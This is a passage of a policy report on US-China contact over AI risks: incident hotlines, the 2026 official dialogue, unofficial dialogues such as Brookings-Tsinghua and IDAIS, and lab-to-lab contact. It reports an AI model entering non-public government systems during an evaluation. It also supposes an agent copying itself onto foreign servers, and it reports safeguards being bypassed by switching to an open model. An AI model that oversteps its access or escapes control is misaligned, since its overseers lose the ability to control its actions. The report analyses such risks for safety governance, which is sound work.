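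The wording of the 2015 agreement would not work for AI accidents because it covered only what governments conduct or "knowingly support". If an American company lost control of an agent that then entered a Chinese network, the US government would have done neither. An AI agreement would need to say what each government must do about its own companies' systems, such as requiring the companies to report an escape and help stop it.

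The time it takes to agree on terms is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Nuclear experts spent four or five years on basic terms while the weapons changed slowly, but several generations of AI models could appear in that time. Unofficial AI dialogues will involve many disputed concepts, and it makes sense to start with the few terms an urgent warning would contain. A Chinese engineer who reads that an American company has "contained" an agent needs to know whether the agent has stopped running or only lost its connection to the internet.

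Experience with the email address for cyber incidents suggests that an official AI line should also handle routine reports. Handling more than 2,000 minor incidents gave staff on both sides practice that a line reserved for emergencies would not provide. A busy line is also more useful to both governments, so they would lose more by closing it, though the nuclear dialogue was useful and still did not last.

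The American decision to end that dialogue shows the risk of linking channels. Washington had made unofficial talks depend on progress towards official ones, so a lack of progress would eventually end the unofficial talks. Unofficial talks can also displace official ones, and Beijing used them as an excuse to avoid official talks. For AI, this second risk is smaller while the official dialogue agreed in September 2026 continues. If the official dialogue stops, an unofficial one is more likely to survive with a sponsor other than the two governments and a purpose, such as comparing test methods, that is worth pursuing even if official talks never resume.

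## Setting up the government channel

The official AI dialogue of September 2026 is the second that Washington and Beijing have tried to start. The first produced a single meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side in Geneva. China's side was led by diplomats who manage relations with America, from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Four agencies that deal with AI, responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry, supported them, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

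According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the dialogue much as it had treated climate talks, partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips. Both sides called the talks constructive and said they wanted more, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects.

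The one agreement on AI that followed under President Biden came in Lima in November 2024, when he and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, connects this with the popular fear that leaders will let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. The agreement didn't set up a contact for either government to call, and it doesn't cover bad advice from a machine. A president who launched missiles because an AI system wrongly reported an attack would still have made a human decision.

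After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in safety talks and concentrated on chips and computing power. That changed when he visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced it. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had the narrower aim of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

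Reports in July said the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). By early September, Bessent was reportedly due to lead them (Chen, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026).

### What the two governments announced in September

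Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Within a week, both governments had published the outcomes of Xi's visit. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

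| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

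The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference is harmless in a speech but could cause confusion in a warning, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A duty officer might wonder whether an ordinary AI agent that has broken into a hospital network counts as an "SI incident".

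Neither text names a ministry, sets a threshold for warnings or requires a response. China's public summary also leaves out the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, as EconoTimes noted.

### Did the November session take place?

It is not clear that the dialogue took place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for it. A week earlier, Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised this as a new "Shenzhen dialogue".

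The presidents met there on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua did not report a session of the dialogue or the opening of the incident channel, and neither did AsiaOne in its account of Bessent's remarks the next day.

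Yonhap suggested in September that "the next exchange" meant the presidents' meeting. If so, the two governments kept their promise. If they meant a working session of officials, their accounts of Shenzhen do not show that one took place. The accounts also do not identify who staffs the incident channel, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether it works.

The military AI agreement that Bessent announced after Shenzhen needs similar care. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi spoke about human control of AI in general and did not mention the military.

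### Which ministry should lead

The choice of lead ministry determines who can speak for the government and which other disputes can interrupt the talks. The Treasury has access to the president, a regular Chinese counterpart in Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and a record of reaching agreements with him, but it does not test AI models. Treasury Secretary Bessent is also an advocate for the US in its technological race with China. Shortly before the September talks, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

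A technical lead would fix the shortage of expertise, but CAISI, the American testing body, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. Chinese officials would be discussing safety tests with a department whose other staff were trying to slow down China's AI industry. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have also differed over chip restrictions, so moving the dialogue between their departments could change its leaders' views on those restrictions as well as their expertise.

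A security body such as the National Security Council, which helped lead the Geneva talks, is better placed to stop a misunderstanding from becoming a military crisis. But China would then probably send its own security officials, who may be the least willing to describe an accident.

China has not said publicly who leads on its side. On 24 September its commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). The foreign ministry, which led in 2024, does not seem to be in charge now.

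Ministries can share the work. After the 2015 cyber agreement, a high-level dialogue handled policy while other staff ran the email address for incidents. An AI channel could work the same way, with Bessent and He keeping political control and a permanently staffed office handling warnings.

### The expertise–authority gap during an incident

Suppose engineers in San Francisco discover that their company's agent has copied itself onto servers in Shanghai. They know which passwords it is using and how to stop it, but they cannot speak for the United States. They tell the company's managers, who tell a federal agency, which tells an official with the authority to warn Beijing. The Chinese duty officer then has to find the right ministry, and the ministry has to find the company that runs the servers. The warning changes hands six times, which takes three hours if each handoff takes half an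 hour, and a mistake at any stage can make the instructions for stopping the agent useless.

The gap has a different form in each country. American companies know the most about their own systems, and Bessent said in May 2026 that everything they had done with the government so far had been voluntary. An American official can pass on a company's plan to shut an agent down, but may not be able to guarantee that the company will follow it. Chinese leaders can give orders to companies more easily. However, junior officials may be reluctant to admit an accident to foreigners before someone senior approves, and the agencies with technical knowledge may sit behind the diplomats, as they did in Geneva.

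The gap matters most in the first hours of an incident. Deciding in advance what the duty officer may disclose without asking anyone would help more than sending more engineers to a twice-yearly dialogue, which would not solve the problem. These disclosures could be limited to the basic facts that any warning has to contain, none of which would require a company to reveal how it trained the model.

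The governments could also agree that, once a duty officer has confirmed that a warning is official, engineers from both sides may join the call while the officials listen. This would remove two or three handovers. CAISI and its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, could supply people who understand both the systems and the officials. Lawyers would have to clear such calls under export rules beforehand.

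### What counts as an incident

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could misread a technical event as an attack without shared criteria.

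An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it is to set a reporting threshold. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the two governments had to report only incidents that caused serious damage, this one might not qualify. But if the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese security staff would have seen an American system breaking into a government network. A threshold based on where a model goes would catch such cases better than one based on the harm it does.

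Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. This makes sense for an agent that runs on a company's own computers, but it works less well for open models, which anyone can download. If criminals in another country use a Chinese open model to attack an American port, Beijing may not know. The channel should carry questions as well as warnings, so that the Americans can ask whether the Chinese developer recognises the behaviour and knows how to stop it.

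Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* provisionally recommends limiting the channel to shared risks, such as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, and unintended effects across borders. Clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to the other state would be handled elsewhere. This limit keeps the channel from becoming a place for accusations. In the first hour, though, neither side may know whether an intrusion is an accident, a crime or an operation by the other government, so staff should be able to report what they see before anyone decides on its cause. A government could abuse this rule by calling a failed cyber operation an accident, which is a good reason to review each incident afterward, as Godek and Elmgren recommend.

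### Who answers at night

In winter Beijing is thirteen hours ahead of Washington, so a nine-to-five day in Washington runs from ten at night to six in the morning in Beijing. Because normal working hours do not overlap, a channel staffed only by day would always be closed on at least one end.

Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working forty hours each, not counting leave or illness. A desk with an official, an engineer and an interpreter needs about thirteen people. That is cheap for a government, but frontier AI engineers are scarce and expensive. One compromise is to keep officials and interpreters on duty at all times and engineers on call at home, with a promise that one will join within, say, fifteen minutes.

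The duty officer must also have permission to reply, or the channel will be as slow as China's military hotlines. The officer should be able to confirm receipt, ask technical questions and wake senior officials without waiting for political approval. A confirmation that makes no commitments is easier to authorise than a conversation, and the sender would at least know that somebody has read the warning.

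Commentators have compared the planned channel with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was originally a teleprinter that carried written messages. Writing also suits AI incidents, because an interpreter can easily mishear a network address or a version number over the telephone, and engineers can check and forward a written message.

### Published designs and existing hotlines

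Logogram recommends a bilateral channel that both sides use routinely so that it stays ready for emergencies. It would be voluntary and carry only technical information. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit. CATALINK, proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, would instead be a last-resort link between the leaders of nuclear states. The table gives an assessment of how each would perform as an AI incident channel.

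| | Logogram | Godek and Elmgren | CATALINK | Chinese military hotlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Fast, if staffed at all hours | Fast for notices, slow for meetings | Fast, if leaders are available | Slow; up to 48 hours to respond |
| **Expertise** | Good; technical by design | Good, especially for definitions and reviews | Thin; it connects leaders | Military rather than technical |
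| **Protocols** | Voluntary and narrow | The fullest, from definitions to review | Direct messages between leaders | Notice, consent, appointment |
| **Resilience** | Against neglect | Against neglect | Against broken networks | Weak; calls have gone unanswered |

Routine use prevents neglect, and sturdy equipment keeps a line working when networks fail, but neither makes a government answer. In August 2022, for example, China cancelled the talks on safety at sea held under the maritime agreement. The talks later resumed, which supports Godek and Elmgren's claim that the two countries can keep such a dialogue going over the years, but does not show that it will be available in a crisis.

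All three designs would still improve on the existing hotlines, which have no agreed way to describe an AI system and nobody at the other end who can tell an engineer what to disconnect. It would probably be best to combine Logogram's narrow technical line with Godek and Elmgren's definitions and reviews to support it. A link between leaders is worth having for the rare incident that starts to look like war, but it would be poorly suited to incidents such as a stolen password.

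A bilateral channel also seems to suit Beijing. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance, but that China would keep talking to the United States through their dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This fits the observation of an expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) that China has tended to use multilateral forums for publicity and private bilateral channels for serious messages in a crisis. Trump opposed global AI rules at Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), so a narrow bilateral channel may be the only form of contact that both presidents accept.

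### Does the link to trade protect the channel?

The AI dialogue began through the trade talks and might not have started otherwise. The September round of trade talks was the eighth, so the negotiators already knew one another and were used to meeting. Both governments want something from the trade talks, including lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The presidents met three times in 2026 and planned to meet again in Miami in December. A government that walked out of the AI talks would risk disrupting both the trade talks and the presidents' meetings.

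The link also exposes the channel to trade disputes. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts thought new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain the détente. If the tariff truce collapses, officials may cancel the next round of trade talks without considering the AI discussions attached to them, or they may deliberately withhold the AI discussions as leverage. Taiwan is another danger, as the climate talks showed in 2022. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations.

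The September text leaves room to separate the incident channel from trade talks. It lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel as one item and the trade consultations as another, although China's commerce ministry had placed the first AI discussion under the trade mechanism two days earlier. Negotiators could keep using trade rounds for AI policy discussions, where a delay of some months does limited harm. The incident channel should have its own staff and budget, and a written understanding that it stays open if other talks stop. An angry president could still close it, but that would take a separate decision, and cancelling a trade meeting would not be enough.

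### The case against official talks

Critics suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to gain time or to win concessions on chips. Their suspicion has some support, since the Chinese side used the Geneva safety dialogue to object to chip controls. The risk of such concessions would be greatest if one American negotiator handled both safety and trade, because that person might loosen a restriction to keep a summit from failing.

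So far the evidence is against such a trade. The two sides kept export controls out of the September talks. The Commerce Department's new chip curbs came three days before the presidents met in November, and they also covered chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also described the chip dispute as unresolved. A later bargain is still possible, but agreeing to talk did not stop Washington from tightening its controls.

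Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators were suspicious too. They said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls anyway, which it did. If each side thinks the other is talking for tactical reasons, both may send people with orders to reveal nothing.

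The record so far also gives some support to Kimmel's worry that governments may want to talk without acting. The Geneva talks produced no projects, the Lima statement created no channel, and the September agreement had no public staffing plan two months later. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

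Supporters can answer that an incident channel does not depend on agreement about guardrails. Neither country has to slow its research or give up a chip restriction to report that an agent has escaped. Logogram's design therefore imposes no enforceable commitments and gives neither side a special advantage. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could impede even that.

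This answer is strong for the incident channel but weaker for the broader dialogue, whose value depends on what officials do between meetings. It also assumes that the channel will start operating. The email address for cyber incidents took almost nine months to set up, and the same allowance would give the AI channel until about June 2027. If the two governments have not staffed it, agreed on what to report and exchanged a test message by then, the critics will have the stronger case.

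## Running unofficial AI dialogues between scientists and former officials

Between the official meetings of May 2024 and September 2026, Americans and Chinese regularly discussed AI risks in two unofficial series of meetings. In one, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) bring together former officials and security specialists to talk privately about military AI. In the other, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), prominent computer scientists meet and then publish a joint statement.

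### How organisers run a dialogue

These dialogues usually start with one host institution in each country. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, report that Brookings and CISS settle the topics, venue, format and participants together. Each side needs some people who understand the technology and some who know what their government might accept. CISS keeps a pool of nearly thirty Chinese experts who meet among themselves between rounds, so someone who misses a trip can still contribute. Hosts need to choose topics carefully because participants might reveal their country's offensive AI capabilities, a risk IAPS discusses in *Topics for Track IIs*.

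A dialogue's funder can end it, as the Pentagon did with the nuclear dialogue in 2020. The Brookings–Tsinghua series therefore relies on private money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, accepts no money from corporate AI labs. But private donors have their own causes, and Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, used a public event about the dialogue to promote his slogan "no harm to citizens".

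When a dialogue meets in a neutral country, neither side is at home, and delegates usually don't need a visa from the rival government. Brookings and CISS meet in third countries, including in Munich in February 2024 and February 2025. Meeting in one of the two countries makes it easier to see serving officials. The digital economy dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations met in Washington in October 2024, according to its *Consensus Agreement* (2025), and in Beijing a year later.

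The participants then agree on what they may repeat outside. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the group published nothing for its first few years, which eased the pressure on the conversations. He also credits dinners and private talks between sessions with creating personal ties that helped the group continue online during the pandemic.

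Participants who want to publish together have to decide whether the text should record agreement or difference. A consensus statement is easy to quote, but every signatory can demand weaker wording. Parallel texts, in which each side sets out its own view, show where the two differ but give officials no agreed text to adopt. Authors can also limit what their names commit them to. The INHR/CNAS recommendations on AI and biology, from a three-sided dialogue, state that members took part as individuals and do not necessarily all agree with the text.

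Finally, the governments have to learn what was discussed. Brookings and CISS invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments. In another series, which met in Thailand in May 2024, the American team saw Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to see them again afterwards. One member, a former senior official, described the usual method as debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" (DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*). He could only hope that the Chinese participants did the same.

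### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American officer, started the project in 2019, with the first round that October. The group had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). By June 2026 it had held fourteen, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The group has averaged about two rounds a year, but only two came after February 2025.

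The founders worried about an arms race in military AI. According to Meserole, one could start if each country believes the other does not understand how AI systems fail. Each would then expect its rival to rush, and so have a reason to skip its own safeguards. Before the early rounds, both teams therefore exchanged memos on how AI can fail. Meserole found these the most useful papers because they showed that the experts on the other side knew the dangers. It is not known whether the memos changed any generals' minds.

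The teams had few real cases of military AI to discuss, so they invented some. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, began with short hypotheticals about accidents with AI-enabled weapons. She wrote them so that either country could have been at fault. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider says their choices showed what each side feared most. At later meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

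The dialogue's most tangible product is a pair of glossaries, one by each team. The American experts published their first terms in August 2024, nearly five years after the first round. They added nine in March 2025 and one in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The nine came from a list of twenty that the two sides had discussed in Munich (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025)). Xiao and Zhu write that the teams reached consensus on 25 terms but still differed on how to separate "autonomy" from "intelligence". The published glossaries put the two sides' definitions next to each other without merging them.

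Some of the American definitions in the glossary differ noticeably from ordinary usage. Many researchers use "existential risk" for threats to humanity's survival, but the glossary's definition also covers events that would permanently harm 20% of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. The glossary has no official standing, so American officials may not use the term this way.

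The organisers describe uneven progress. Xiao and Zhu write that the talks "progressed haltingly" as relations worsened. Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had met its original aims, but political tension had limited its results and each new round of sanctions made it harder to talk. According to Brookings, Ryan Hass, one of the dialogue's American leaders, said in 2026 that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others brought sudden advances.

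### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The table gives the main requests from each meeting. Its figures for the first four meetings are counts of the names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists one more name for each of the first three.

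| Meeting | Signatories | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Near Oxford, October 2023** | 19 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| **Beijing, March 2024** | 24 | Red lines: no AI that copies or improves itself without human help, seeks power, deceives its makers, helps build weapons of mass destruction or conducts cyberattacks |
| **Venice, September 2024** | 31 | An international body for safety authorities; proof of safety from developers; global funds for safety and verification research |
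| **Shanghai, July 2025** | 32 | Compulsory testing and monitoring of advanced models; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| **London, April 2026** | The four founders and others | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

Most signatories are academics, but some have other backgrounds. The heads of two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and RealAI, signed in Beijing. A former president of Ireland and a researcher from the American company Anthropic signed in Venice. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an agency with direct government ties, signed in Shanghai.

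The Venice requests were the most ambitious. Gardels prints them in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories wanted an international body to make sure states register advanced models and set "tripwires" for dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines. The research funds would eventually reach a third of global spending on AI research and development.

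By the London meeting, the signatories saw misuse of AI by people as the main danger and loss of control as a later risk, with today's cyberattacks as a warning of it. Their proposed remedies had also changed. The statement, published in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), recommends that the leading AI countries each build their own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological skills. It also recommends that developers give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that they can repair security holes before attackers find them, and that governments share signs of attacks. The signatories no longer asked for a global authority, but they did want governments and developers to sign a legal compact that would delay the release of models above an agreed level of hacking ability.

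Events explain much of the change. By April 2026, AI systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and the signatories expected people with very few resources to have some of a state's hacking abilities within a year. The new subject is also easier for governments than a ban on self-improving AI, which would restrict their own companies.

IDAIS seems to have better access to Chinese officials than to American ones. After the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice they met a group of policymakers. IDAIS describes no similar session with senior American officials, and none of the five meetings took place in the United States.

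### Other formats

The series that met in Thailand began discussing AI in about 2018 and concentrates on weapons. In one exercise, an algorithm fails and a weapon from an imaginary country kills another country's pilot. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country could prove it had tested the weapon properly. The group therefore moved from general principles to standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

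The National Committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund run a digital economy dialogue that also covers chips, data and wireless networks, and includes people from industry. In October 2025 its participants asked both governments to start talks on AI safety, focused on testing methods that work in both countries. They also wanted a separate dialogue, protected from political pressure, in which leading labs and safety experts would discuss loss of control (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025)). They noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

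Some dialogues cover a narrower subject. In November 2025, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association brought experts together in Beijing to discuss biosecurity, and later issued a joint statement on preventing accidents and misuse involving AI and biotechnology.

A broader Track 1.5 dialogue, set up in 2023, held its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with cooperation on AI among the topics. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks as participants, but the only American participant it names is the Asia Society, a private organisation. If no American officials attended, the meeting would have conveyed American views to Beijing more directly than Chinese views to Washington.

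### Did the ideas reach official texts?

Several ideas from these dialogues later turned up in official statements or plans. Each has at least one other plausible source.

| Idea | Unofficial source | Official result | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI belongs on the presidents' agenda | The series that met in Thailand | Agreement in November 2023 to hold AI talks | ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject |
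| Humans decide on nuclear use | Brookings–Tsinghua, by April 2024 | The presidents' statement in Lima, November 2024 | Officials were already negotiating it |
| Threats from non-state actors | IDAIS London, April 2026 | US agenda for the May 2026 summit | New models had alarmed officials directly |
| Comparing ways of testing models | Digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | A task for the new official dialogue, according to Bessent in November 2026 | Both countries already had testing bodies |
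| A global safety body with model registration | IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | None between the two governments | |

The best-known claim concerns the nuclear statement. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said in 2025 that he was proud the presidents had endorsed a principle the two teams had agreed on. Forrest went further and traced the agreement to the glossary. That is very unlikely, because the glossary appeared less than three months before the Lima meeting, when officials had already been negotiating the sentence for months.

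The group's discussions could have come first, since it had been meeting since 2019 and reporting privately to both governments. But the analyst Matt Sheehan also recommended the same pledge in February 2024, in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*, as a symbolic first step that would require little of either side. Showing that the dialogue supplied the idea would take a draft or an official's recollection. It is easier to believe that Chinese officials found the sentence less suspicious because their own experts had already discussed it with Americans.

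The dates fit the idea that the London scientists influenced the turn to non-state actors, but officials had their own reasons to worry about this threat. The scientists met from 17 to 19 April 2026. Before the presidents met in mid-May, the US Treasury signalled that they would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", as Hass and Chan note in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. Both the scientists and the officials were reacting to the same new models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), these had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks.

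ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, credits statements such as the one from Beijing with informing later official negotiations. The table supports at most a limited version of this claim. The two governments took up only cheap ideas that they could carry out without other countries. Proposals that were expensive or needed an international authority have made no progress, however eminent their signatories. Drafters of such statements may have more success if they include at least one request that two ministries could carry out within a year.

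### How far the same people recur

Lists of signatories and delegates show how much these dialogues depend on the same people. Within IDAIS, 58 people signed at least one of the first four statements. Seven signed all four, if Zhang Ya-Qin is counted as a Venice signatory, a point on which the two lists disagree. The seven are the four founders, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield and two organisers. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement. The meetings bring in new people, but the series would struggle without its regular participants.

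The different series also share people and institutions, mainly on the Chinese side:

- Fu Ying co-founded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and signed the IDAIS statements of Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.
- Xiao Qian helps run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and was a delegate to the digital economy dialogue in October 2025. She is also vice dean of a second Tsinghua institute, whose head, Xue Lan, signed the same three IDAIS statements as Fu.
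- CISS held four dialogues on AI with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026).
- Five of the fifteen people from China who signed in Shanghai list a post at Tsinghua.
- The Berggruen Institute helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua series and hosted IDAIS in Venice, where its president signed the statement.

The Americans overlap much less. Eight attended the digital economy dialogue in October 2025, and four spoke for the Brookings team at its public event that January. None of the twelve signed any of the first four IDAIS statements.

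Tsinghua is thus a shared weakness. If its leaders were ordered to stop meeting foreigners, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue would end, and IDAIS would lose two of its founders and several regular signatories. The digital economy dialogue would lose only two known members of a Chinese delegation of at least sixteen and would keep its Chinese organiser. For redundancy, a new dialogue with a different Chinese host is therefore worth more than another with Tsinghua, even if Tsinghua's experts are better.

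An essay in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes such networks as a strength, because people who know one another could keep talking through other routes if a single dialogue closed. This helps when a sponsor withdraws or two hosts quarrel, but not when the people themselves can't travel or no longer have permission to speak. Overlap also lets someone who attends two dialogues tell each group what the other has learned, and one or two such people are enough.

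### The charge that it is only talk

Hass has heard doubts about Track 2 both inside and outside government. The China Focus essay favours the dialogues but supplies some of the best evidence for these doubts. Private foundations pay for the American side, while a separate group of security think tanks shapes policy in Washington, and the two rarely mix. For example, no procedure exists for passing the glossary's definitions to the US government's standards body. Chinese researchers, by contrast, are closer to their government, so Americans cannot be sure whether they are hearing independent analysis or an official message.

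The Geneva meeting of May 2024 also casts doubt on how well the dialogues worked, since one of their main purposes was to prepare officials for such meetings. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met at least nine times and reported to both governments, and in April they had published suggestions for the official agenda. Hass nevertheless calls the meeting "shambolic", because the two delegations arrived unprepared and with different expectations.

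American participants reply that a dialogue supplies ideas and governments decide whether to use them. Jack Shanahan, the former Pentagon AI chief, who took part in the Thailand meeting, says he can be cynical too but thinks it is right to try. His colleagues add that talks on principles alone would have been empty, and point to their draft standards for testing weapons as something practical.

The Chinese reply puts more emphasis on timing. Xiao argues that when governments are not ready to discuss a subject, scholars should study it so that the work exists once they are. Her colleague Sun Chenghao thinks scholars and retired officers can help with questions too sensitive for officials, such as which non-nuclear weapons should always stay under human control. Chinese hosts also discuss the criticism. Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), a podcast with guests from two Shanghai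 universities and the technology company Alibaba, includes a segment on whether Track 2 is "merely talking".

Xiao's argument is convincing for slow work such as definitions, which are still useful years later. It is weaker for briefings, which go out of date quickly, and sponsors cannot use it to tell patient preparation from failure. If American and Chinese officials in the new official dialogue use the glossaries to write their first incident forms, or adopt the weapons group's rules for investigating accidents, the preparation will have been useful. If they start from nothing, the sceptics will have been largely right about the effect on governments, though the experts will still know one another.

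## Contact between AI companies, testing bodies and laboratories

An AI company will often be the first to learn of an accident with its own model, and its engineers have the logs. Yet lab-to-lab contact is the least developed of the five levels of contact between the United States and China.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests what such contact could add. The company's engineers first tried to defend themselves with closed American models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the engineers switched to an open Chinese model, as Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A developer could lift such a block for defenders it trusts, but the defenders have to know whom to ask, and a Chinese power company in the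 same position would probably have no contact at an American developer.

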